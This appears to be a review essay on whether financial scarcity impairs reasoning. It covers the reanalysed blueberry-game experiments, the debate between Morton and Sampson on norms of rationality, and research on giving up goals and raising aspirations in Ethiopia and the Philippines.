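The tests measure what people are able to do, not whether they choose rationally. A farmer who solves fewer puzzles before the harvest has lost some capability, but he may still be choosing rationally if he takes suitable means to his ends, as far as he can identify those means. If the effect is real, a shortage of money reduces people's capability in two ways, by limiting what they can buy and by making it harder for them to find the best use of what they have.

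### A game with too few shots

In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2012) created scarcity in a computer game. Players of *Angry Blueberries* fired blueberries at seven targets on each level. They earned one point for each target hit and three more for clearing a level, and every point improved their chance of winning a raffle. "Rich" players had 150 shots, or 15 per level, while "poor" players had 30, or three per level. Some players in each group could borrow extra shots when they ran out on a level, but each borrowed shot took two from their total.

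The experiment had 68 players. Among those who could not borrow, the poor took longer than the rich to aim the first shot of a level (about 3.2 seconds compared with 2.3) and earned more points per shot over the whole game (2.31 compared with 1.67). Among those who could borrow, the poor borrowed 24% of their budget and the rich 2%. Borrowing lowered the poor players' scores. Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity causes what psychologists call *tunnelling*, in which people focus on the immediate problem and neglect other things, such as the interest on a loan.

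The same three researchers reported in 2015 that scarcity can also make people more consistent. Many people would cross town to save $50 on a $300 purchase but not on a $1,000 one, even though the $50 would buy the same things afterwards. People who are short of money seem less prone to such context effects, perhaps because they already have other uses for the $50 in mind. They may therefore come closer than richer people to meeting the standards of expected utility theory, at least in choices of this kind.

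### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

Shah and the original co-authors (2019) reran the blueberry game with 974 players after exclusions and replicated its main results, finding the same differences between rich and poor players. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, however, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) show that the rules of the game can explain those differences.

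Early shots earned more because more targets were left. On average, the first shot on a level earned 2.81 points, the third 1.80 and the fifteenth 0.69. Poor players who could not borrow had to stop after three shots, while rich players often went on to the less profitable ones. If two players aim equally well and successive shots earn 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points, a player who takes three shots averages 2.33 points per shot and one who takes all five averages 1.8. The original data showed no significant difference between rich and poor on the first three shots of a level. That experiment was too small to rule out a difference, but the larger one showed that any difference was negligible. The poor players took longer to aim, but this did not make them more accurate.

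The difference in borrowing has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only after using up their shots on a level, so poor players had the chance on 45% of levels and rich players on 2%. When they could borrow, the poor did so 69% of the time and the rich did so every time. But only 40% of the rich players ever had the chance, and they may not have been typical.

To compare the groups more fairly, tho Pesch and colleagues ran a new version with 174 players. Each player got ten offers to spend shots on insurance against a drought that might destroy some of their points. Eight offers were worth buying and two were scams. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, the poor should have bought less of the good insurance. They bought 4.74 of the good offers on average and the rich bought 4.92, a negligible difference, and the poor bought fewer of the scams. This weakens the case for tunnelling,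 but the experiment is far from a test of poverty itself, because losing points in an online game is not much like losing a home. Tho Pesch and colleagues also departed from the analysis they had registered in advance.

Real borrowing may partly resemble the game. Someone who never runs out of money never has to decide whether to take a payday loan, so poor people could take more of these loans than rich people even if both would choose the same way when they needed one. Diners on a tight budget have to add up prices, so they face a different task from diners who can afford anything on the menu. In an eye-tracking experiment that tho Pesch and colleagues describe, people with less to spend looked more at the prices on a menu and less at information about a discount, but they were no less likely to ask for the discount.

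Other attempts to repeat the scarcity studies have had mixed results. One team failed to reproduce the 2012 paper's first experiment, on mental fatigue. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies picked at random from a list of eligible research on scarcity. Collins's blog post *Replicating scarcity* reports that only four produced a significant result, even though the new samples were 2.5 times the size of the originals. Six effects went in the opposite direction. O'Donnell and colleagues do not treat this as a replication rate for the whole field, because the studies differ so much. In 2023, Shah and other researchers behind the original experiments replied that the audit had mischaracterised the literature.

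The evidence on context effects is also divided. FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value*, an online record of replications, lists one successful replication of the 2015 paper and one failure, which came from the audit. A study of Zambian farmers by Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022) is consistent with the original paper. People in experiments often refuse to swap an item they have just received for another of similar value, but the farmers were less prone to this when resources were scarcer. However, Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Status and Decision-Making Behavior*, found no significant link between income and susceptibility to decoys, which are inferior options that make another option look better. That experiment had only 41 participants, so it could easily have missed one.

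Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to answer a survey shortly before or after payday. People who answered before payday had less money but did no worse on tests of cognitive function and made decisions of similar quality. They were more impatient about receiving money, but not about when to do a tedious task. Their impatience looks more like a need for cash than a failure of self-control, since money is more useful to people who have almost run out. The results suggest that a temporary shortage of money isn't always enough to impair thinking, but they don't refute the findings about the farmers, who were much poorer and had waited much longer to be paid.

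*Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (2026) reports a field experiment in rural China in which the effect appeared in only one of two provinces. In Yunnan, people who had been thinking about expensive, urgent needs got 54.6% of the Raven's items right, compared with 61.5% for people who had been thinking about cheaper ones. In Shaanxi there was no meaningful difference. The effect did not depend on income or on the time since people were last paid in either province, which is surprising if poverty is what makes such thoughts distracting.

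The behaviour in the blueberry game has held up well, but the tunnelling explanation for it has not. Money worries probably impair thinking in some circumstances. The farmer study is the best evidence for this because Mani and colleagues compared the same people in very different financial situations. Nobody has yet explained why the effect appears in some places and not others. It is still uncertain whether scarcity makes people more resistant to context effects.

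### Morton's argument for different norms

In 2017, before some of these doubts arose, Jennifer Morton used the experiments to argue that norms of choice are not the same for everyone. Philosophers often suppose that all rational agents must take the necessary means to their ends, keep their plans consistent and stick to their commitments. Morton thinks that these norms of "ideal" rationality suit people whose resources are only moderately scarce. Drawing on the accounts in Nelson (2022), in *How Relative Economic Advantage Affects Agential Reasoning*, and Koomen (2024), in *Deliberating in the world*, one can set out her argument like this:

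1. People need norms to get from their reasons to a decision, and they cannot question those norms while using them, just as players cannot debate the rules in the middle of a move.
2. People have limited minds, and no set of norms would reliably lead them to the right decision in every context.
3. So people should have the norms that serve them well in the contexts they usually face.
4. People in severe scarcity usually face urgent problems, and norms that favour the short term serve them best.
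5. So it is rational for them to follow short-term norms, even on the odd occasion when doing so frustrates a more important end.

Morton calls her view *Ecological Rationality*. On this view, a person should deliberate using norms that let her reliably achieve her ends, given her cognitive capacities, "in those contexts C in which she regularly finds herself". Morton compares norms to habits, which one can judge only by how well they work over time, since even a good habit sometimes leads to a bad decision.

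Morton's main example is Herb, who is in a debt trap and borrows more money every month at exorbitant interest. He could get out of debt by claiming a tax credit, giving up lattes and avoiding parking tickets. He knows this, and he would rather be out of debt than keep living as he does. Most philosophers would call Herb irrational. Morton agrees that he would do better to skip the latte, but does not think buying it is irrational, because his short-term way of thinking usually serves him well.

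The tax credit fits her explanation best, since claiming it takes attention now and pays off later. The latte fits less well, because someone good at managing scarce money from day to day should notice the price of a coffee. It isn't clear that Herb's usual way of thinking would support buying one.

Morton also discusses street vendors in India who were stuck in debt. As Koomen describes the study, researchers gave some of the vendors enough money to get out of debt, but within a year these vendors were as deeply in debt as the others. They had spent money they could have kept as capital on urgent needs, such as wedding gifts. Morton takes this to show that habits suited to scarcity can outlast it. But the vendors may not have escaped scarcity for long. Someone with no savings can be out of debt and still need another loan when an unexpected bill arrives, however well she plans.

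The blueberry game gives less support to step 4 than it first seemed to. As tho Pesch and colleagues point out, the first shot on each level earned the most and the levels never ran out, so every player would have scored most per shot by firing once and moving on. At the average rates, this would have raised a poor player's total from about 69 points to 84 and a rich player's from about 250 to 420. The same rule was therefore best for both, although the rich wasted more of their shots. This doesn't refute Morton, since the game lacks the urgency of hunger and eviction, but she needs evidence that different rules work better for people in real poverty.

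### Sampson's defence of a single standard

Sampson (2022), in *Do the Standards of Rationality Depend on Resource Context?*, defends *Ideal Rationality*, the view that the same standard applies to everyone. On this view, people should deliberate using norms that they reasonably believe will "best achieve" their ends, given their cognitive capacities. He thinks this explains why it is usually irrational to procrastinate or to turn down a large tax credit that requires little paperwork.

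Sampson's simplest explanation of the experiments is that scarcity can cause irrationality. People who are worrying about their next meal have less attention left for deciding well, so they may well sometimes act against their own aims. Morton objects because she wants to say more about these people than that they are irrational, and because she worries that the label dismisses their thinking. She also points out that most philosophers who write about rationality have never had to reason under severe scarcity. Nelson develops this point, suggesting that theorists who emphasise stable plans may be generalising from their own stable lives.

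Sampson replies that a theory of how people ought to think need not explain why they fail to. Utilitarians don't have to explain the psychology of murderers, for example. And calling someone irrational need not mean blaming them. A utilitarian might knowingly give to a slightly less effective charity because his brother sits on its board. This would be wrong by his own standard, but blaming him could discourage him from giving at all. Likewise, a person who makes poor choices under great pressure may deserve little or no blame. This is a good answer to the charge of disrespect. It also lets us say that poverty damages people's reasoning, which we could not say if we counted whatever reasoning it produced as correct.

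Scarcity may also change what people want. Perhaps someone who once cared most about saving for college now cares more about buying food, so buying food is rational by Sampson's standard. Morton objects that if we explained every apparent mistake this way, nobody could ever be irrational. Sampson suggests that if someone usually takes the means to her ends but fails to on one occasion, she is probably being irrational, whereas if she habitually fails to, her preferences have probably changed. By this test, habitual procrastinators would not count as irrational, though Sampson elsewhere treats their behaviour as clearly irrational. Nor, perhaps, would Herb, who borrows month after month, even though in the example he still prefers to be out of debt.

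Sampson uses the same idea to explain the blueberry game. He suggests that poor players saw they could not win and decided just to do their best on each round. But players did not have to reach a particular score. Each extra point improved their chance in the raffle, and borrowing lowered their scores, so they still had a reason to care about later rounds.

The person who buys food need not have changed her values. Suppose $100 in a college fund is worth 20 points to her whatever her income, while $100 of food is worth 50 when her family is hungry and 5 when it is not. She should buy food when her family is hungry and save when it is not. Her choice changes because her circumstances affect which use of the money does more good, as they did for Bernoulli's pauper. Defenders of Ideal Rationality can explain many short-term choices this way, by treating scarcity as another fact people should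 take into account. According to Nelson, Morton thinks this would often make people's reasoning too complicated to resemble how they actually think. But people can act on the fact that their children are hungry without much calculation.

Sampson's most direct objection is that Morton relies on a doubtful psychological claim. Herb already knows that he would be better off without the latte. If he could easily act on this knowledge, his usual habits would not seem to excuse him. Morton must therefore hold that people find it extremely difficult to switch from short-term to long-term thinking, even when they know it would help. Sampson thinks they do it all the time. Most poor people do not abuse addictive drugs, sell them or shoplift regularly, although doing so can be very rewarding in the short term. He infers that they can see the long-term harm as clearly as anyone else and act accordingly.

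Koomen considers this a strong objection, and it raises doubts about the example of Herb. But people may avoid shoplifting because they think it is wrong or because it has never occurred to them, and neither reason requires thinking about the long term. It may also be easier to follow a fixed rule against something dangerous than to judge whether today is a good day to fill in a tax form. So Sampson shows that poor people often act in their long-term interests, but not that they find it easy to switch whenever they need to.

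### How far apart the two norms are

Sampson's norm takes account of the agent's cognitive capacities, so it doesn't require people to reason in ways they can't. The main difference between the two norms is that Sampson's selects the norms that would *best* serve a person's ends, while Morton's selects those that would serve them *reliably* in the contexts she usually faces. To see how often they select different ones, suppose a person makes 100 decisions. Some are urgent, and on each of these she gains 10 points for thinking short-term and nothing for thinking long-term. On the rest, the reverse is true. She can either stick to short-term thinking or stop before each decision to check which kind of thinking it needs. Checking always gives her the right answer but uses up some points.

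| Policy | 90 urgent decisions | 50 urgent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always think short-term | 900 | 500 |
| Check first, using 2 points each time | 800 | 800 |
| Check first, using 0.5 points each time | 950 | 950 |

If checking uses up 2 points, a poor person who mostly faces urgent decisions should stick to short-term thinking, while someone who faces an even mixture should check. Both norms can support this result. Morton would say the two people have different contexts, and Sampson could say each is using the norms that best achieve her ends. If checking uses only half a point, both people should check. The two norms could agree here too, since the habit of checking would serve both people reliably.

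The poor person who doesn't check will get ten decisions wrong. As the table shows, she can still be rational if she fails to notice that they are exceptions, because noticing them all would use up more than it gained. But Herb has already noticed, so the only question is whether he can act on what he knows. If he can't, he may be excused under Sampson's norm too, since it takes his capacities into account. If he can, a norm of acting on such knowledge would serve his ends more reliably than his present habit, so he seems to fall short even by Morton's norm. The disagreement about Herb is therefore largely about psychology, though Morton may still insist on judging his habits as a whole, where Sampson would judge the single choice.

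Nelson finds a related problem in sudden changes of fortune. A woman who has always been comfortable and has good long-term habits might lose her job and be unable to pay next week's rent. If her reasoning is judged by the contexts she usually faces, she should keep thinking long-term, but she plainly needs to deal with the rent. Nelson suggests that Morton can handle such cases if good habits of reasoning include noticing when circumstances have changed. This is sensible, but it brings Ecological Rationality even closer to the view it was meant to replace.

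Both norms also apply to everyone. Morton denies that all agents should follow the same rules when they deliberate, but she judges every agent's rules by whether they help that agent achieve its ends. Koomen illustrates this with the philosopher John Broome's thought experiment about a world where people who reason about means and ends consistently fail to get what they want, while people who trust their instincts succeed. Morton thinks people there should stop reasoning about means and ends, but only because this would help them achieve their ends. If Morton is right, capability and context affect which procedures an agent should use but not the standard for comparing them, much as with bounded optimality for computer programs. Neither norm requires agents to have any particular ends.

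The practical difference may be small as well. Morton argues that governments should design programmes that poor people can rationally respond to. Sampson replies that if poor people predictably make certain mistakes, governments should allow for those too. Either way, the measures Mani and colleagues recommend would help: reminders, assistance with forms, and programmes that farmers can join just after the harvest.

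### Poverty and planning for the future

In *Trapped in the Present*, Morton (2024) later put more emphasis on people's circumstances than on their habits of thought. She argues that being poor essentially involves living in a context that systematically undermines a reasonable person's ability to pursue future ends. She calls this ability *prospective agency*. It includes planning, but also bringing up children, living up to principles, and working for causes that may never fully succeed.

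Lack of money is only one of the obstacles poor people face. A factory worker in Bulgaria told World Bank researchers that people could not make plans because the factory might lay them off or close the next day. In the United States, a coffee shop's scheduling software may cut a worker's hours at short notice because rain is likely, which makes it hard to arrange childcare or attend college. Applying for welfare can also take time and attention that people could use to improve their situation.

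Morton describes homeless people in Bucharest who spent hours queuing for food and shelter but suffered most from boredom. She uses the word *scaffolds* for the jobs, schools and other institutions that give people a way to work towards something. Without them, people may have plenty of time to think about the future but no way to affect it, so the time is of little use for planning.

Morton acknowledges that richer people can face some of the same obstacles. An executive may have to deal with one crisis after another and think about nothing else. But she can pay someone to manage her savings and can probably change her job, while a poor person often can't do either. A pensioner on a tiny, guaranteed income is the opposite case, because he is poor but knows exactly what to expect. Morton replies that inflation could still erode his income, and that he has few opportunities to pursue anything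 beyond his immediate needs. She isn't trying to define poverty strictly, and she accepts that it comes in degrees.

This account depends less on the scarcity experiments than Morton's earlier argument did. She cites the claim that scarcity makes people neglect the future only as a possible further reason why poverty persists. Even someone who reasons perfectly can't plan around a work schedule that changes every day. The findings of tho Pesch and colleagues fit this account well, since the poor players in their analysis faced different choices from the rich but did not seem to think worse.

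The account also has policy implications that are easy to miss if one looks only at income. Some American school districts give free lunches only to children whose parents can prove that they are poor, and a little extra income can end a family's eligibility. Other districts feed every child, and Morton thinks that families there are less poor, because they don't have to spend time proving their need or worry about losing the lunches. For similar reasons, a higher minimum wage might help workers less than she would like if their hours remained unpredictable. A guaranteed basic income could even make planning harder if governments paid for it by cutting public services that people rely on.

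Morton argues that most people care about things that require the ability to plan for the future, and that even those who do not should be able to choose it. She does not claim that every agent must value this ability. A Buddhist monk who tries to live in the present may have a good life without it. But someone who seems not to care about the future may have stopped caring because there was no point in planning for it. One of the homeless men in Bucharest, who was too old for manual labour and lacked the education for other work, said he no longer had any desires.

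## Studies of people who lower or give up their goals

The man in Bucharest who no longer had any desires seems to have lost something, but people often feel better after giving up a goal they can't reach. Psychologists have studied what happens when people give up such goals, and economists have tested what happens when somebody encourages poor people to aim higher. Both kinds of study help show when people should fit their goals to their means, but few show whether a person's values changed or only her goals.

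### Letting go and starting again

The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and colleagues argued in 2003 that people whose goals have become unattainable are helped by two abilities, *disengagement* (giving up the effort and the commitment) and *reengagement* (finding something else to pursue). An injured runner disengages when she stops training for the Olympics and stops dwelling on them, and reengages when she takes up coaching. Disengagement should spare her further failures and free her time and energy for other things.

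According to Haase (2021), many studies have linked the abilities to let go of goals (disengagement) and take up new ones (reengagement) to well-being and to mental and physical health. Most researchers measure these abilities with a questionnaire by Wrosch and colleagues, which asks people how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. In 2020, Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath combined results from more than 30 samples totaling 7,241 people. Well-being correlated with disengagement at 0.08 and with reengagement at 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

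*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combines 235 studies. It also covers *flexibility*, a general willingness to adjust one's goals to one's abilities and circumstances. "Distress" in the table includes depression, anxiety and stress.

| Correlation with | Well-being | Distress | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
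| Disengagement | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Reengagement | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

People who give up goals easily are slightly less distressed, but no happier. Those who find new goals tend to be both happier and less distressed. These relationships are modest. How easily people give up goals accounts for only about 1% of the variation in distress, and how readily they take up new ones accounts for about 7% of the variation in well-being.

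They also don't show that changing goals makes people feel better. Someone in good spirits may find it easier to take up new goals, or may describe herself more favourably on a questionnaire. About 36% of the studies followed people over time or were experiments, and these gave similar results. But even a study that follows people over time can miss a trait that makes them both change goals and feel better. Optimism is an obvious candidate, since it had a correlation of 0.41 with reengagement. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because results varied widely between studies and researchers may have left weak results unpublished.

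Some findings conflict with these results. In *Individual differences in goal adjustment*, people who disengaged more easily had less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities. *Regoaling*, a paper about the parents of seriously ill children, describes the evidence on reengagement as mixed. In some studies it helped only people who had trouble letting go, and sometimes people who reengaged were more distressed.

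Capability seems to matter more for finding a new goal (reengagement) than for dropping an old one (disengagement). Riddell and colleagues grouped resources such as time and money with people's beliefs about how much control they have, and found that this group had a correlation of 0.22 with reengagement and almost none with disengagement. The first figure comes from only 14 results, and the grouping mixes what people can do with what they think they can do. But it makes sense that people with more options would find it easier to start again. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on disengagement, describes an experiment in which people tried to solve impossible anagrams. Those who were optimistic and felt in control gave up sooner than others if they had another task to turn to.

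### A changed value, goal or belief

A mother who stops saving for her daughter's university education may care less about university than she used to, which would be a change in her values. She may care just as much but have decided to pay for a trade course first, which would be a change of goal. Or she may have come to believe that her daughter won't get in.

As in the clinic example, her best goal depends on the chances of success as well as her values. If she comes to think her daughter is unlikely to get into university, she may switch to the trade course and still value university as much as before.

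The questionnaires can't separate these cases. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* counts it as reengagement when someone finds a new path to the same goal, or a new goal that serves the same higher purpose. Neither requires a change in values. Riddell and colleagues also describe someone who stops looking for a romantic partner and works on self-improvement instead. Her behaviour suggests that she has let go of the original goal, but she may still be attached to it years later.

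Research on success and failure also suggests that beliefs are involved. *How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald, 2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after doing well and lower them after doing badly. The further their performance was from the goal, the more they changed it, with a correlation of 0.51. People's confidence in their own ability seemed to explain much of this link. We would expect this if failure mainly taught people about their abilities, as it might teach the mother about her daughter's chances.

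Researchers could test whether the mother's values have changed by changing her options. If she eagerly accepts a free university place for her daughter, she probably valued it all along, though the offer might have revived her interest. To test the role of beliefs, researchers could give a random half of a group of parents accurate information about the chances of admission. If those parents changed their plans but still ranked a guaranteed university place above a guaranteed place on a trade course, the information would have changed their goals without changing that ranking. The most informative study would ask people separately, before and after, how they rank the outcomes, how likely they think each one is, and what they plan to do.

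### When an aspiration discourages

In economics, an aspiration is usually a level of income, wealth or education that a person hopes to reach. It differs from Simon's aspiration level, which tells an agent when to stop searching. Genicot and Ray (2017), in *Aspirations and inequality*, model a parent who divides her lifetime income between her own consumption, *c*, and investments that determine her child's wealth, *z*. If her aspiration for the child's wealth is *a*, she maximises

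u(c) + w₀(z) + w₁(max(z − a, 0)).

The first term is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, and the second is the satisfaction she gets from her child's wealth, regardless of her aspiration. The third is the extra satisfaction of exceeding the aspiration. Within each term, every further unit adds less than the one before.

The first units above the aspiration are therefore the most satisfying, so she has a strong reason to exceed it if it is within reach. But if she would have to give up too much consumption to get there, she does best to ignore the aspiration and invest as if the third term did not exist.

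For a numerical example, let the three terms be 10√c, 5√z and 5√(z − a), with the last counting only when *z* is above *a*. Suppose each unit the parent gives up makes her child one unit wealthier. The best investments are then:

| Aspiration for the child's wealth | Parent with an income of 100 | Parent with an income of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 | 56 | 32 |
| 40 | 64 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 |

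An aspiration of 40 makes the richer parent invest more and the poorer one invest less. The richer parent gives up on any aspiration above about 61, and the poorer one on any above about 31. Both parents have the same aspiration, weigh consumption and their children's wealth in the same way, and choose the best option they have, so they act differently only because their incomes differ.

In this model, a person's aspiration depends on her own income and the incomes she sees around her, rather than on her choice. If everyone else gets richer, a poor parent's aspiration may rise so far that it no longer motivates her, even though her own position hasn't changed. Genicot and Ray show that effects like this can divide a society into richer and poorer clusters.

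In this report's terms, an aspiration in the model is part of the parent's values, because it affects how she ranks outcomes and does not involve her beliefs. Genicot and Ray take aspirations as given and do not try to explain why people should have them. Their model predicts how much a parent will invest, but it can't be used to judge whether her aspiration is rational.

### Films in Ethiopia

In *The Future in Mind*, Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher aspirations would lead poor people to invest more. They worked in Doba, a remote district of Ethiopia where few people had seen much television. In 2010 they invited randomly chosen households to watch four 15-minute documentaries about people from similar places who had escaped poverty largely through their own efforts. A second group watched a comedy programme, and a third only answered surveys. The experiment included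 1,152 households in 64 villages, and the researchers found 96% of the households again five years later.

By then, the husbands and wives invited to the documentaries were each working about 28 minutes a day more than those who only answered surveys. Their households spent 36% more on schooling, owned 29% more in durable goods such as phones and furniture, and had trouble getting enough food for about 2.4 months of the year, compared with 2.7 in the survey-only group. They did not consume more overall. Most of these figures are self-reported. The comedy had little effect on most outcomes, though people invited to it reported half an hour less leisure a day than the survey-only group, for no obvious reason.

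Bernard and colleagues asked people what income, wealth and education for their eldest child they would like to achieve, and what they expected to achieve in ten years. After five years, the documentaries had raised an index of these aspirations by 0.12 standard deviations and an index of expectations by 0.21. The rise in expectations may partly result from the extra investment, because households that had already built up more could reasonably expect more.

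Several results suggest that people's basic values had not changed. They were no more patient about money than before and no more willing to take risks. Families spent more on schooling even though the documentaries said little or nothing about it as a way out of poverty, so they were probably acting on something they already cared about. It is harder to tell whether people had new goals or new beliefs. They felt slightly more in control of their lives after six months, but not after five years. Their beliefs about how much fertiliser would increase their harvests did not change. They may have become more hopeful about their prospects in some way that these questions missed.

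### Big dreams in the Philippines

Raising aspirations had a worse result in the Philippines. McKenzie, Mohpal and Yang (2022), in *Aspirations and financial decisions*, randomly assigned 190 groups of microfinance clients, most of them women with very small businesses, to aspirations training, financial education, both or neither. The aspirations training used eight one-hour sessions to encourage people to set big goals and teach them that people with small dreams see only barriers. The researchers interviewed 2,464 clients about two years after the training.

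| Outcome | Average without training | Effect of aspirations training |
|---|---|---|
| Savings goal for education (pesos) | 14,753 | +7,116 |
| Total savings (pesos) | 7,424 | −356 (not significant) |
| Total debt (pesos) | 11,262 | −1,734 |
| Business investment in six months (pesos) | 1,692 | −630 |
| Sense of control over one's finances (score) | 41.8 | −0.8 |

McKenzie and colleagues think that people set goals they could not reach, became frustrated and invested less, as Genicot and Ray's model predicts. They rule out the possibility that people saved up and then spent the money on their businesses, because the lender's records showed no rise in savings at any stage. The clients also had little room to save, since their households reported spending more each month than they earned.

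The frustration explanation is plausible, but McKenzie and colleagues did not measure frustration directly. Clients who received no training also reached only about 5% of their savings goals on average, so falling far short was normal. Financial education reduced people's sense of control nearly as much as the aspirations training did, without raising their savings goals or clearly reducing their investment, so a weaker sense of control can't be the whole explanation. It is also unclear how much harm the aspirations training did. The loans carried interest equivalent to 48% a year, so some clients may have been better off borrowing less, and the training had no clear effect on the value of their businesses or on their household possessions.

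The two experiments may have had different results because they encouraged different kinds of aspiration. The people in the Ethiopian documentaries had started out about as poor as the audience and described the steps they had taken, such as saving for three years to buy a water pump. Viewers could decide for themselves what to aim for. Participants in the Philippine training were told to dream big. But the experiments also differed in their populations, the length of their programmes and the outcomes they measured. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people in the same place to modest or ambitious goals.

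Other trials have had mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues mention one with microfinance borrowers in Mexico, where the effects were positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In another trial they mention, higher aspirations did not lead people to invest more in housing. Bernard and colleagues report that in a trial in Kenya by Kate Orkin and others, people's aspirations rose when they became wealthier. This fits the idea that people adjust their goals to their means, so low aspirations can result from poverty as well as cause it.

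### Feeling better and choosing well

Evidence that people benefit from giving up a goal does not show that they were rational to give it up. Suppose a student has a 0.5 chance of qualifying as a doctor, which she values at 100 points. Continuing involves stress that she counts as a loss of 10 points, while quitting would leave her with an ordinary job worth 20. Continuing is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, which is more than 20, so by her own values she should continue. She may still feel much better the week after she quits, and a questionnaire on anxiety would measure only that improvement.

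Quitting can also be rational and still leave her less happy than some people who foolishly carry on. If her chance of qualifying were 0.2, continuing would be worth only 10 points, so she should quit even if she then felt miserable for a year and counted that as a loss of 5 points. To judge such choices, researchers would need to know what she values and how likely she is to succeed, as well as how she feels afterwards.

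In Genicot and Ray's model, a higher aspiration never makes a parent more satisfied, because it can only reduce the amount by which she exceeds it. In the numerical example, raising the richer parent's aspiration from 0 to 40 lowers her total satisfaction from about 141 to 124, but her child ends up with 64 units instead of 50. If her own satisfaction were the only test, she should have no aspirations, but a parent who cares about her child might be glad to have the higher one.

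Low aspirations can also rest on mistaken beliefs about capability. Suppose a farmer thinks a new business would have a 0.05 chance of success. Success would be worth 100 points, and trying would use up 10 whether or not she succeeded. By her estimate, trying is worth −5 points, so it is rational for her not to try, and her estimate may even be reasonable given what she has seen. If her true chance is 0.6, trying is really worth 50 points, but she won't discover this because she never tries. Like the fox, she could also decide that she never wanted a business, which would make the mistake harder to correct.

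People in Doba may have been in this position. They scored twice as high as Western samples on a measure of fatalism, the belief that chance or fate controls what happens to people. Most had better-off neighbours who were already doing much of what the documentaries showed, but they may have thought these neighbours had advantages they lacked. The stories of people who had started out as poor as they were may have been more convincing.

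The clients in the Philippines may have made a different mistake. They learned that they could not save as much as they had hoped. If they invested less because they had lost confidence in general, they drew too broad a conclusion, since failing to save on a very low income is weak evidence about whether a business investment would be profitable.

Encouraging stories can mislead people too. Bernard and colleagues chose people for their documentaries who had succeeded, so viewers saw no one who had worked just as hard and stayed poor. The results in Doba suggest that aiming higher did not, on the whole, harm viewers. But a person who learns only from success stories may overestimate her chances as badly as the farmer underestimates hers. To find out who has set their goals too low, researchers would need to compare what people expect with what happens to others like them who try.
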